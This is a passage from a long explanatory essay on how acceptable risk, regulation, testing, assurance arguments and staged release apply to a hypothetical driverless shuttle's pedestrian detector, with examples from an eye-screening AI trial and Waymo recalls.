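The residents' complaint is about who bears the risk. At the measured rates, the detector is 40 times as likely to miss someone on a rainy night as on a dry day, so the hospital's night shift bears far more of the risk than daytime shoppers do. People across a whole region can have the same complaint. KANW's *Advocates urge New Mexico lawmakers to enact stricter regulations* (2026) quotes Rod Montoya, a state representative who thinks driverless trucks will help with a driver shortage but dislikes "the idea of us being the guinea pigs".

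People can also disagree about which error is worse. If the developer makes the detector more sensitive, it will miss fewer pedestrians but mistake more shadows for people. A parent at the kerb would probably welcome the change, but a standing passenger with a bad hip might not, because the shuttle would brake hard for shadows more often.

These disputes need different remedies. Better crash statistics can narrow a dispute about the baseline, but the town can't use them to decide whether a night nurse should face 40 times the risk of a daytime shopper.

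### Missed cases and false alarms in eye screening

The developers of IDx-DR, a system that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, set limits on both kinds of error in advance. Diabetic retinopathy is a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. The US Food and Drug Administration authorised the system in 2018. It decides whether to refer a patient to an eye specialist without a doctor interpreting the photographs.

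Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) describe the trial in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. They set two thresholds beforehand. Sensitivity, the share of people with more than mild disease whom the system detects, had to exceed 85%. Specificity, the share of people without it whom the system correctly clears, had to exceed 82.5%. The trial produced complete results for 819 people:

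| | System found disease | System found none |
|---|---|---|
| More than mild disease (198 people) | 173 | 25 |
| No more than mild disease (621 people) | 65 | 556 |

These counts give a sensitivity of 87.4% and a specificity of 89.5%. The trial recruited extra people at higher risk, and after correcting for this the researchers reported 87.2% and 90.7%. Both results are above the thresholds, but the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true value could still be below 85%.

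If 100 out of 1,000 patients have the disease, a system with the corrected rates misses about 13 of them and refers about 84 others unnecessarily. Suppose the developer could adjust it to miss only five, but with 200 unnecessary referrals. Its specificity would fall to about 78%, below the threshold, so the adjusted system would fail. Yet it would find eight more people with the disease, with 116 more unnecessary referrals. A patient might well think a better chance of keeping their sight is worth an extra trip to a specialist. A clinic where patients already wait months for a specialist might disagree, because unnecessary referrals delay treatment for others.

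The specificity threshold still serves a purpose because it rules out a system that refers everybody, which would have 100% sensitivity but be useless. The shuttle needs a second limit for the same reason, since a detector that reports a pedestrian in every image never misses one. But where to set the two limits depends on how many false alarms people will accept for each additional detection, and the trial could not determine that.

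### What surveys have found

Researchers have tried to find an acceptable level of risk by asking people. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people in China. They asked whether traffic risks of different frequencies were acceptable, telling some respondents that the risks came from self-driving vehicles and others that they came from human drivers. They then compared the frequencies that equal shares of the two groups accepted.

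One survey produced two criteria for self-driving vehicles. People would tolerate the vehicles if they were four to five times as safe as human-driven ones, but half of the respondents would find the risk broadly acceptable only if it were about a hundredth of the current traffic risk. If human drivers kill one person per 10 million km, the tolerable limit is one death per 40 to 50 million km, and the broadly acceptable limit is one per billion. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence would take at least 120 million km of driving without a death for the first limit and 3 billion km for the second, so even a single survey leaves a very wide range of possible criteria.

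In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) used three studies with more than 4,500 participants to examine how safe a self-driving car would have to be before people would choose it over a human driver, and why they demand so much safety. They attribute the high demands partly to algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust automated decisions, and partly to most people's belief that they drive better than average. A man who thinks he is safer than 80% of drivers will see a car that is merely safer than the average driver as less safe than driving himself.

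They asked about using a car, while Liu and colleagues asked about accepting a risk on the roads. Neither question quite fits a resident who will never ride in the shuttle but has to cross in front of it every day.

Newer British research suggests that the wording of a safety standard matters a lot. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes six workshops in Leicester, Stirling and the Norfolk village of Acle, with separate sessions for drivers and non-drivers. Participants discussed whether automated vehicles should be as safe as a "careful and competent" human driver. They found the phrase ambiguous, but broadly accepted it once they understood that it meant a higher standard than the average driver. Many drivers thought most people already meet that standard, but many non-drivers disagreed and said they feel unsafe on the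 road. When participants considered descriptions of road incidents, they often assumed that a careful and competent driver would have avoided them, a much stricter standard than the phrase suggests.

The participants described good driving as behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, and most knew little about real collision rates. *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, from the research company DG Cities, supports this with a survey in which 92% of respondents underestimated how many people were killed or seriously injured on UK roads in 2023. The average guess was less than half the official figure. A person who does not know the current risk can hardly judge whether a new one should be a fifth or a hundredth of it.

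An older objection to such surveys is that people may not act on what they say they would tolerate. Opinium (2026) surveyed 2,050 UK adults in March and found limited trust in driverless vehicles. Meanwhile, more people are riding in them in the US and China. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* cites an International Energy Agency estimate that private robotaxi fleets in the two countries more than doubled in 2025, to 8,000 vehicles. People may also change their minds with experience. Opinium found more openness in the West Midlands, where companies have tested automated vehicles, and suggests that local exposure may partly explain this.

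People's behaviour is also a poor guide to the risk they tolerate. Those who choose to ride in robotaxis may be the people least worried about the risk, or they may not know how large it is. Their choice also doesn't show what risk pedestrians would accept, and pedestrians cannot opt out. Surveys are probably more useful for finding out what people care about, such as the risk to non-drivers, than for deriving a figure like 0.25%.

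### What the law requires

*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) examined the UN, EU, German and UK rules for automated vehicles. Most of these rules compare an automated vehicle with a human driver, but they do not all use the same driver for the comparison. None explicitly defines "safety" or "risk", so the researchers inferred their meanings from context. Several of the rules have since changed.

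| Rules | Status in early December 2026 | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157, for Level 3 vehicles | In force | A competent and careful human driver |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426, for Level 4 vehicles, which need no human driver within their ODD | In force | A competent and careful human driver, within the ODD |
| New UN rules for automated driving systems | Adopted in June 2026 | A competent and careful human driver |
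| German approval regulation (AFGBV) | In force | Inconsistent |
| British Automated Vehicles Act | Passed in 2024, with the safety principles still in draft | Careful and competent human drivers, and better road safety overall |
| US federal rules on driving performance | Planned | Undecided |

#### The UN and the EU

UN Regulation 157 and the EU regulation both define a risk as unreasonable if it is higher for vehicle occupants and other road users than with a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle. Both allow some risk to remain. The EU regulation also gives an indicative figure of one death per 10 million hours of operation. For a shuttle that averages 20 km/h, this is one death per 200 million km, one-twentieth of the human drivers' rate in the earlier example. Nolte and colleagues note that the regulation leaves it unclear how developers should deal with concerns beyond accident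 statistics.

In June 2026 the UN's forum on vehicle regulations adopted its first global rules for fully automated driving. According to the Department for Transport, the rules set the same minimum as the older UN regulation, which is that an automated vehicle must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers will also have to get their safety management audited and monitor their vehicles after release.

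The forum adopted identical rules under two international agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, countries accept one another's approvals. The US, Canada and China voted under a 1998 agreement, which has no such provision. Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026) says that under the 1998 agreement, the rules take effect through each country's own regulatory process, so the US vote does not yet bind any American manufacturer. Reports differ on when the rules will enter into force. WAM says in about a month, but a UN official told AFP that he expected January 2027, and the British government also expects early 2027.

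#### Germany

Germany's AFGBV, which regulates driverless vehicles, contains conflicting standards for acceptable risk. One passage says that a vehicle must not endanger life and limb at all, and another requires the authorities to revoke a permit if they cannot rule out such a danger. Another provision allows risks no greater than is typical of local traffic. An annex on testing calls for evidence that the vehicle is safer than human-driven ones.

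A shuttle exactly as safe as local traffic would pass under one of these provisions and fail under the others. Nolte and colleagues point out that the absolute passages, read literally, would prohibit driverless vehicles, because no developer can remove all risk. They warn that developers may need court rulings to find out what the regulation means.

#### Britain

The British Act requires principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads safer with them than without them. The government published ten draft principles in June 2026. Most describe behaviour, such as adapting to the weather and interacting safely with the emergency services. One concerns who bears the risk. It calls for vehicles to avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", but the draft does not define "disproportionate".

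The government decided against a numerical target, arguing that early deployments will be too small to show whether a vehicle has met one, that crash risks differ between types of road, and that crash figures arrive only after a vehicle has been authorised. These are good reasons not to base authorisation on crash counts alone. However, the government then assumes that if a vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the fleet will be as safe as such drivers. Examiners may be able to see within a few hours whether a shuttle slows down near a school, but that is too little time to tell whether it fails to detect one pedestrian in 400 or one in 200.

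The definition of the benchmark, a careful and competent driver, is also not fully settled. The draft describes this driver as better than the average driver, where the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. The workshop report recommends explaining that the standard is in effect that of "only the very best drivers", which would be considerably stricter. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a definition based on drivers who qualify for driving examiners' training.

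In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents supported the careful-and-competent standard and 39% opposed it. Some wanted a more ambitious standard, and others doubted that vehicles could meet this one. In *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* (2026), the industry association techUK supports both the standard and the decision not to use numerical targets. In *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, Clinch and Chamberlayne set out a law firm's objection that telling vehicles to "be considerate around" vulnerable people is weaker than the Act intends. Parliament still has to approve the final text.

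#### The United States

US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and there is no federal standard for how well an automated vehicle must drive, but NHTSA wants to create one. Stillman reports in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* that the agency plans to identify "behavioral competencies" and tests for them, and to finish before President Trump's term ends. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, wants manufacturers to know "with certainty" whether a vehicle meets the requirements.

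NHTSA planned to begin in October 2026 by asking for comments on how to measure performance. The Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026), dated 19 November, covers the agency's proposals on tyres and on lamps for automated vehicles but mentions no such request, so the timetable may have slipped. Meanwhile, the agency has been removing regulatory obstacles. Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that on 26 June it proposed to drop the brake-pedal requirement for vehicles without manual controls. On the same day, NHTSA withdrew AV STEP, a proposed voluntary programme for evaluating automated vehicles.

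NHTSA's approach would give developers more certainty than Britain's, because a test has a definite result. But developers may train their systems for the published tests, and a shuttle could pass all of them and still fail to detect people on rainy nights. British officials will have more freedom to consider such a weakness, but developers will find their decisions harder to predict.

Until the federal standard exists, the rules depend on the state. KANW reports that six states require companies to obtain permits and state authorisation to test or operate automated vehicles. New Mexico requires only five days' notice and compliance with traffic law, not a permit, safety data or a preliminary test. City transport departments want more influence over the federal rules, and their association, NACTO, responded to NHTSA in *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026).

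None of these laws would settle the argument over the shuttle. They do not specify whether it may miss 0.25% or 0.5% of pedestrians. They also give the residents little support for a limit that applies in every condition, except for the British wording on groups, which is undefined.

### How the choice of limit changes the test

The shuttle's developer cannot even plan the test until somebody chooses a limit. The failure-free test works as it did for emergency braking, except that the developer counts encounters with pedestrians instead of kilometres. For 95% confidence that the miss rate is below a limit $p$, the number of independent encounters without a miss must be

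$$n\ge\frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

| Whose limit | Maximum miss rate | Encounters needed without a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | 0.5% on average | about 600 |
| Town | 0.25% on average | about 1,200 |
| Residents | 0.25% in every condition | about 1,200 in each condition |

Rainy nights make up 5% of encounters. A developer who simply runs the shuttle and records what happens therefore needs about 24,000 encounters to collect 1,200 on rainy nights. At 500 encounters a day, the operator's test would take a little over a day and the residents' about seven weeks, or longer in a dry season. (In practice the operator's test should take longer too, since a single day cannot represent a year.)

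The operator's test provides almost no evidence on the residents' question. Only about 30 of its 600 encounters would be on rainy nights, and a detector that misses 4% of pedestrians has a 29% chance of missing none in those 30.

The residents' limit is easier to test, though. If the detector misses at most 0.25% of pedestrians in each condition, its average is at most 0.25% however often it rains. The developer therefore doesn't need to know whether rainy nights make up 2% or 3% of encounters, which earlier decided whether the shuttle met the town's limit. The developer can also seek out each condition deliberately, which reduces the number of encounters needed from 24,000 to 3,600. The encounters within each condition still have to be a fair sample, because testing only with noon images would again miss the effect of low sun.

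More tests also give a good detector more chances to fail. One that misses 0.05% of pedestrians in every condition has a 55% chance of passing a single test of 1,200 encounters, but a 17% chance of passing all three. If the residents asked for separate tests in 20 kinds of weather, light and street, the developer would need at least 24,000 encounters, even if it deliberately sought out each kind.

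The parties need to agree on the limit before the test, because once they know that the detector misses 0.355% of pedestrians, everyone can work out which limit produces the result they want.

### Ways to settle the dispute

*From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) describes three responses when a system fails a requirement. Engineers can change the system, revise the requirement or narrow the conditions in which it applies. The paper's example is a simulated braking system that failed for children, for pedestrians crossing from left to right, and in bad weather.

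The shuttle's developer could train the detector on more rainy-night images, or the town could raise its limit. The operator could also stop running the shuttle on rainy nights, which would lower the average miss rate to about 0.16% and satisfy the town. The residents would still object to the 0.5% on dry nights, and the night shift would have to walk home in the rain. Revising the requirement is the cheapest response for the developer, so it matters a great deal who has the authority to revise it.

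#### Adopting the strictest limit

The town could adopt the residents' rule. Nobody would then have to accept a higher miss rate than they had agreed to, which is a strong argument when the people at risk cannot avoid the shuttle. The rule is also easy to explain, and as the test calculation showed, it makes the frequency of rain irrelevant.

But this method gives a veto to whoever demands the strictest limit. A single resident could demand a limit of 0.01%, and the developer would need about 30,000 encounters without a miss in each condition. Waiting can also lead to more injuries. In the earlier example, the minibuses injured ten people over a distance in which the shuttles would injure six, so keeping the minibuses for that distance would mean four more injuries. The British government uses a similar argument against demanding more than careful and competent driving. The argument holds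 only if the shuttle is already safer, which is often what the two sides dispute. To protect residents, a strict limit on misses may also expose passengers to more false alarms.

#### Averaging the limits

With equal weights, the average of the operator's and the town's limits is 0.375%, and the detector passes. If the town's limit has more than 58% of the weight, the detector fails. The decision then depends on the weights, which have no obvious source.

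Averaging is most reasonable when both sides have similar claims, neither number is supported by much evidence, and a delay would hurt both. Each side gives up something and the service can start. Averaging also takes some account of each side's view, whereas the strictest limit reflects only the most cautious view. However, it rewards exaggeration. If the operator had asked for 1% instead of 0.5%, the average would be 0.625%. It also cannot include the residents, because they want a rule about how the misses are distributed, and a rule cannot be averaged with a number. Even if the town found a way to include them, the residents who walk at night would still bear most of the risk.

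#### Separate limits for each group

The town could set one limit for pedestrians by day, another for pedestrians at night and a third for injuries to passengers. This would address the residents' complaint, because good performance in daylight could no longer offset poor performance at night. Separate limits follow the same idea as the British principle on disproportionate risk and Koopman's constraint on harm to identifiable groups. They also let the town set stricter limits for people who did not choose the risk.

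Checking a separate limit for each group takes a lot of data. If wheelchair users make up 1% of encounters, the developer needs 120,000 representative encounters to include 1,200 with wheelchair users, which takes 240 days at 500 a day. Collecting 1,200 encounters with wheelchair users on rainy nights would take about 13 years if they go out in the rain as often as everyone else. Staged tests could shorten this, but somebody would have to show that they resemble real encounters. Somebody also has to decide which groups get a limit, and any small group they overlook is left unprotected.

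The limits may also conflict. If the detector can meet the pedestrians' limit only by braking for so many shadows that it exceeds the passengers' limit, no setting satisfies both. This shows that the detector needs to improve, but it does not help a town that has to decide this year.

This method seems the fairest for the shuttle among those that produce a limit, as long as the town uses only a few groups with clearly different risks.

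#### A legal mandate

A legislature or regulator can impose a limit even if the parties never agree. The residents can vote against the people who set it, and a developer can plan for it. Participants in the British workshops also clearly supported having government set the benchmark, and were reluctant to let developers set their own or assess themselves.

The present mandates are weak because they mostly pass the difficult choice to someone else. "Careful and competent" leaves the miss rate to officials, and the German regulation contradicts itself. An exact number in law would solve that problem but could be wrong for a particular street, and lawmakers may be slow to correct it. A mandate can also override a minority. If most voters live far from the route, they may accept an average that leaves the night shift at risk. A law is still the only one of these methods that can end the dispute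 without everyone's consent, so the town will probably need one whatever else it does.

#### Ethics-based assurance arguments

A safety case is normally an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2023) extends it into an argument that using the system is ethically acceptable. The developer has to consider the benefits, the risks and any loss of people's control over their own lives, and then argue that they are fairly distributed among the people affected.

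For the shuttle, the developer would have to state that passengers gain a cheap ride, that the operator gains revenue, and that people walking at night bear most of the risk and may gain nothing. It would also have to justify this arrangement or change it, perhaps by running the shuttle more slowly after dark. The residents could challenge a particular claim instead of opposing the whole project. Unlike the other methods, this one requires the developer to give reasons, and people may accept a decision they dislike if they can see that someone took their objection seriously.

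However, the argument does not set a limit, and two careful authors could reach opposite conclusions from the same principles. The author also chooses whose interests to include. In *Toward a Harmonized Approach*, Loba, Salem and colleagues (2025) use stakeholders' concerns to add requirements to safety arguments. They derived these concerns from their own experience of writing and assessing such arguments, and the outsiders they consider are mainly certification bodies and approval authorities. They call an argument sound if domain experts judge that its authors have dealt sufficiently with the remaining uncertainty. This is a sensible test of the engineering, but the residents have no part in the judgment.

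Participants in the British workshops also distrusted information that came directly from manufacturers. An independent assessor could review the argument and ask the residents which claims they dispute. If they dispute the claim that a 4% miss rate on rainy nights is fair because such nights are rare, someone with authority will still have to rule on it.

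## Safety arguments and deployment under an incomplete specification

Once someone with authority has set the limits, the shuttle's developer must argue that the shuttle meets them. The argument will rest on a list of operating conditions that is probably incomplete and on test data that may not represent the town. The town can judge how far to rely on the safety case only if the developer states these weaknesses in it. The developer can then restrict the first release to account for them, for example by keeping the shuttle in its depot while the sun is low.

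### Four levels of uncertainty

Burton and Herd's *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* uses a hierarchy from the economist Sheila Dow to separate doubts that shrink with more testing from those that do not.

| Level | What is uncertain | Example from the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The outcome, because of random variation | A detector with a fixed miss rate misses 71 of 20,000 pedestrians in one test and 64 in the next |
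| 2 | How strongly the evidence supports a figure | After 71 misses in 20,000, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.28% to 0.45% |
| 3 | Whether the evidence is complete and relevant | The team filmed its daylight scenes around noon |
| 4 | How the system and its surroundings work | Nobody knows that the height of the sun affects the detector |

Numbers work well at the first two levels. Testing four times as many encounters halves the width of the interval. At level 3, people can still express their doubts as subjective probabilities, but more noon footage will not reduce those doubts. At level 4, people cannot give reliable figures and can at best rank how well they understand different parts of the problem.

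The low-sun example shows that the lower levels can be misleading on their own. The true miss rate was 0.55%, which lies outside the interval in the table. With four times the footage, it would lie even further outside the interval.

Burton and Herd also grade each uncertainty by severity. It is mild if there is enough information for a precise judgment, severe if there is only enough for a partial one, and ignorance if there is not enough even for that. They assign high confidence to an argument only if its uncertainty is mild at all four levels. For a network that recognises pedestrians, they find possible ignorance at level 4, because nobody fully understands what makes something a pedestrian.

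Most of their suggested remedies change the task. The developer could require the detector to find every obstacle, human or not, which removes the need to define a pedestrian. The shuttle would then probably brake hard for cardboard boxes more often. The developer could also restrict the environment or keep collecting observations after release.

### Recording doubts in the safety case

In 2011 Hawkins and others proposed splitting a safety case into an argument that the system is safe and a confidence argument that gives reasons to believe the first. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), from the University of York, uses this structure. It presents the safety case as a diagram, with a black square marking each claim that needs a confidence argument.

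These arguments can concern context, evidence or inference. Suppose the shuttle's safety case claims that it brakes for pedestrians in rain, and supports this with a test in which the detector found 98% of pedestrians in rainy images. The claim depends on context, since the ODD has to describe the rain that falls in the town, and on evidence, since the test images must be correctly labelled and new to the network. It also depends on an inference from single images to braking. This inference is the weakest part, because a detector that misses a pedestrian in one image may keep missing him in the next ones, and better labels would not fix that.

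For each of the three, the developer has to justify the assertion, list the remaining doubts, and explain why they are too small to matter. The list of doubts is probably the most useful part, because a conventional safety case gives its author little reason to write one.

A confidence argument also rests on assertions that someone could question, and so would any further argument made to support them. The developer has to stop somewhere, and it is reasonable to stop when resolving the next doubt would change neither the decision to release the shuttle nor the restrictions on it.

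Another approach is to write counter-arguments, often called defeaters, into the safety case. The author of a safety case usually hopes it will succeed and may look mainly for evidence in its favour. A defeater is a specific reason why a claim might be false, and the author has to refute it or leave it visibly open. The shuttle's might include these:

- The test images show streets that also appear in the training images.
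- The labellers overlooked people in deep shadow.
- Someone has moved the camera since the test.
- Nobody has tested the detector with a low sun.
- Pedestrians may behave differently once there is no driver on board.

*Can you trust your ML metrics?* (Herd and Burton, 2024) describes a method by Goodenough and others that expresses confidence in a claim as the share of defeaters, or reasons to doubt it, that the developer has eliminated. If the developer has dealt with the first three of the five doubts, the score is 3/5, but this does not mean the claim is 60% likely to be true. The developer could raise the score to 4/6 by adding a trivial doubt and refuting it, so the list of open doubts is more useful than the score. For instance, the developer could address the low-sun doubt by restricting when the shuttle may run.

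It also matters who looks for the doubts. Favarò and colleagues report that certified safety experts write Waymo's safety case, independently of the people who developed or apply its release methods, and that another internal reviewer checks for bias. This should catch many engineering errors, but everyone involved works for Waymo, and a resident of Hospital Lane might raise doubts that none of them would think of.

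### Turning doubts into numbers

Herd and Burton use subjective logic to combine test results with doubts about those results. In this formalism, an opinion about a claim has three parts that add up to 1. They are belief $b$, disbelief $d$ and uncertainty $u$. After $r$ successes and $s$ failures, they are

$$b=\frac{r}{r+s+W},\qquad d=\frac{s}{r+s+W},\qquad u=\frac{W}{r+s+W}$$

The constant $W$ is normally 2, and it keeps the uncertainty above zero however many tests there are. The developer gets a single estimate of the success rate by adding a share of the uncertainty to the belief. This share, the base rate, is normally a half, so the estimate is $b+u/2$.

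If the results depend on something else, such as correct labels, the developer forms a second opinion about that and uses its belief $b_T$ to discount the first:

$$b'=b_T\,b,\qquad d'=b_T\,d,\qquad u'=1-b'-d'$$

Discounting lowers both belief and disbelief and adds the amount removed to uncertainty. This makes sense because a test with an unreliable label is weak evidence in either direction.

Suppose, using figures from another of the group's examples, that the shuttle's detector must find pedestrians in at least 98% of single images. It succeeds in 39,800 of 40,000 test images, or 99.5%. Somebody checks 1,000 of the labels and finds three wrong, which gives a belief of 997/1,002, or about 0.995, that a label is right. The company that supplied the images claims they are 99.5% representative of real operation but offers no evidence. The developer could enter this claim as a belief of 0.99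 and an uncertainty of 0.01, which corresponds to an estimate of 99.5%.

| Evidence included | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Estimate | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | 0.9950 | 0.0050 | 0.00005 | 99.50% | 99.4% |
| Test results and label check | 0.9900 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 99.25% | 98.2% |
| All of these and the supplier's claim | 0.9801 | 0.0049 | 0.0150 | 98.76% | 96.3% |

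The last column comes from the beta distribution corresponding to each opinion, which is a probability curve for success rates. The final estimate of 98.76% is above the target, but the lower end of the interval is well below it, so a cautious developer would not claim to have met the target.

The estimate falls by less than one percentage point, but the lower end of the interval falls by three. The final uncertainty of 0.015 is what the formulas would give after about 131 tests, although the developer ran 40,000. Another million test images would hardly narrow the interval, so the developer would do better to find out how the supplier arrived at 99.5%.

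Herd and Burton's demonstration has a similar outcome. Their network found 470 of 480 construction signs, or 98%. After allowing for the small number of images and for how well the network's confidence scores matched its results, they recommend assuming that it finds at most 94%.

The results depend on opinions that are themselves judgments. Nobody measured the belief of 0.99 in the supplier's claim, for example. If the developer assigns an unsupported claim a belief of only 0.9, the estimate falls to 94.3% and the lower end to about 81%. To keep the lower end at 98%, the belief would have to be about 0.999. The base rate and the confidence level are also choices. At 99% confidence, the label check alone would bring the lower end down to 97.7%.

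The meaning of "99.5% representative" is also unclear. It could mean that 0.5% of real encounters are of a kind missing from the images. Even if the detector failed in all of them, the overall success rate would then fall by at most about half a percentage point. The method instead treats the claim as a reason to trust or distrust the whole test, which has a much larger effect.

Herd and Burton accept that researchers still have to check how well these distributions capture the real statistical uncertainty. Until then, the final percentage seems a poor basis for passing or failing a detector. The calculation is still useful for comparing doubts, since it points to the supplier's claim under any of the beliefs tried here. It cannot include a doubt that nobody has raised, so it does not help with ignorance at level 4.

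### When the assumptions fail

The safety contract covers only inputs that meet its assumptions, so a developer can satisfy it and still have a shuttle that behaves badly in snow. Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024), in *A Deductive Approach to Safety Assurance*, close this gap by requiring two claims. The sufficiency claim is that the system meets its guarantees when the assumptions hold. The resilience claim is that it copes when they do not. If $A$ means that the assumptions hold and $G$ that the system meets its guarantee, then

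$$P(G)=P(A)\,P(G\mid A)+P(\neg A)\,P(G\mid\neg A)$$

Suppose the assumptions hold in 99% of the shuttle's encounters, and it responds safely in 99.75% of those. In the other 1%, perhaps because the rain has suddenly become too heavy, it responds safely 60% of the time. It fails in about 0.65% of all encounters, and most of those failures come from the 1% outside its assumptions. A perfect detector inside the ODD would still leave a failure rate of 0.4%. If the shuttle instead learned to notice the heavy rain and slow down, so that it responded safely in 95% of the encounters outside its assumptions, the overall failure rate would fall to about 0.3%.

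Hawkins and colleagues describe several problems that make it difficult to detect the edge of the ODD. A vehicle may have no sensor for an attribute and need a proxy. In one of their examples, a car treats rain as having reached the limit when its automatic wipers switch to their fast setting. The developers accept this because the wipers switch before the rain reaches the real limit. Sensors also respond late and drift with age, so the vehicle needs a margin. A drone permitted to fly in winds below 15 km/h, with gusts of up to 20 km/h, could use a simple limit of 12 km/h.

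A vehicle operating near a limit can also stop and restart repeatedly. If the shuttle may run in rain of up to 5 mm an hour, and the measured rate varies between 4.8 and 5.2, it could do this every few seconds. The developer could have it stop at 4 mm an hour and restart only after the rate has stayed below 3 mm an hour for ten minutes. Stopping too early can also be dangerous, since the shuttle might stop in the hospital's ambulance entrance.

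These methods work only for attributes in the ODD model. For the rest, a monitor can measure how much the current input differs from the training data. Fraunhofer IESE's *Using statistical distance measures for evaluating scope compliance at runtime (Part 2)* applies this idea to detecting traffic signs and people. Such a monitor might react to the carnival procession even though no attribute describes it. However, it might also react to harmless images and miss dangerous ones that look ordinary. Burton and Herd add that unusual inputs are hard to define without a good description of the usual ones, and are too rare to show how well the monitor works.

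Hawkins and colleagues also call for a minimum risk strategy, which sets out what the system does when it leaves its operational design domain. Handing control to a person at short notice is often a poor choice. They cite experiments in which drivers needed about 35 seconds to get an automated car's steering fully under control. At top speed, the shuttle would travel about 290 metres in that time.

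In San Antonio on 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo vehicle came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026) reports that the software detected the hazard and slowed the vehicle, but still let it drive into the water. According to WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026), a creek swept the vehicle away, and crews recovered it four days later. A more sensitive water detector might not have helped, because the software lacked a strict enough rule for stopping.

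### Releasing the system in stages

A developer with unresolved doubts can release the system on a small scale first. At Waymo, the Safety Board that weighs the twelve release criteria also decides how a release will happen. Favarò and colleagues describe four ways in which it can limit the risk:

- It can leave new conditions, such as denser fog, out of the ODD for that release.
- It can introduce the software gradually across the fleet and in each city, with extra monitoring at first.
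- It can cap the total mileage.
- It can divide the mileage among cities, because the same ODD may involve much more heavy rain in one city than in another.

A mileage cap limits the expected number of injuries even if the risk estimate is wrong. If a shuttle's developer expects at most one serious injury per million km and caps the first stage of deployment at 50,000 km, the expected number of serious injuries is at most 0.05. If the true rate is ten times that limit, the expected number is 0.5. The cap doesn't reduce the risk per kilometre, so a pedestrian who crosses in front of the shuttle faces the same danger with or without it.

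With a narrower ODD, the developer learns nothing from deployment about the conditions it excludes. If the shuttle stays in its depot whenever the sun is low, the developer will need another way to test the detector in that light, such as driving the route with a person at the controls.

The results of a stage are most informative if the developer has predicted them beforehand. Waymo monitors each rollout to see whether performance matches the predictions behind the approval. Suppose the shuttle's first stage covers four winter weeks in dry daylight, and nobody has considered low sun. At 400 encounters a day and a miss rate of 0.1%, the developer predicts about 11 missed pedestrians in 11,200 encounters. But the sun is low in about five encounters a day, and the detector misses one in five of those pedestrians. Reviewers who check the recordings will count about 39 misses, far too many to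 be chance, and most will be from early morning.

The same stage would have only an 11% chance of including a rarer condition that occurs once in 100,000 encounters, so four weeks without incident would be weak grounds for expanding the service. Favarò and colleagues do not say how long Waymo's stages last or how large they are, so it is impossible to work out what those stages could detect.

### Revising the specification after release

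Burton and Herd describe operation as an outer loop around development. The developer can loosen the restrictions if experience confirms its assumptions, but only after repeating the safety analysis. If experience contradicts those assumptions, the developer should restrict the system or withdraw it until a new safety argument is ready.

Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that after the San Antonio flood, Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and changed its maps on the same day, and that it could update the whole fleet at once because it owns every vehicle. Waymo also suspended its service in the city and recalled 3,791 vehicles while it was still developing a full remedy. WPXI reports that earlier, on 4 April, another unoccupied Waymo vehicle had to be pulled from high water in San Antonio. The recall concerned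 faster roads, so the two events may not have had the same cause, but the April incident was a good reason to ask how the vehicles handle floods.

The right change depends on what the developer discovers. After finding the low-sun problem, the shuttle's developer should add low-sun images to the training data and the sun's height to the ODD model. If the shuttle blocks an ambulance, the developer needs a new acceptance criterion. Adding an overlooked harm to the criteria is legitimate, but raising the permitted miss rate after seeing the results is much harder to defend. The safety case should state which of these changes the developer made.

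Burton and Herd ask developers who change a system to show that improving it in one respect does not make it unacceptably worse in another. Developers also have to show that the change worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its* (2026) reports that on 6 November NHTSA began to examine Waymo's remedy for passing stopped school buses. Most of the reported incidents had happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the corrected software was fully in place. The remedy clearly did not solve the problem, but it may still have helped, because the fleet was growing and people may have reported more incidents.

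Waymo has had a similar problem with closed freeways. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes vehicles driving past ramp-closure signs. Waymo issued a correction in June, but the November recall that Rivers reports again concerned closed freeway lanes. The causes may differ, but the June correction seems to have covered the situations Waymo had seen, while an affected town or driver would expect a rule about closed roads in general.

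### Who carries the risk in the meantime

In the four-week stage, the developer discovers the low-sun problem because the shuttle fails to detect 28 people. Most would probably be unhurt because they would see the shuttle or be out of its path. But they did not volunteer, and the developer gets most of the benefit from what it learns. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that the people who bear a risk are often not those who judge it acceptable, and ask developers to document and communicate the basis for that judgment. This would help the residents object but would not reduce their risk.

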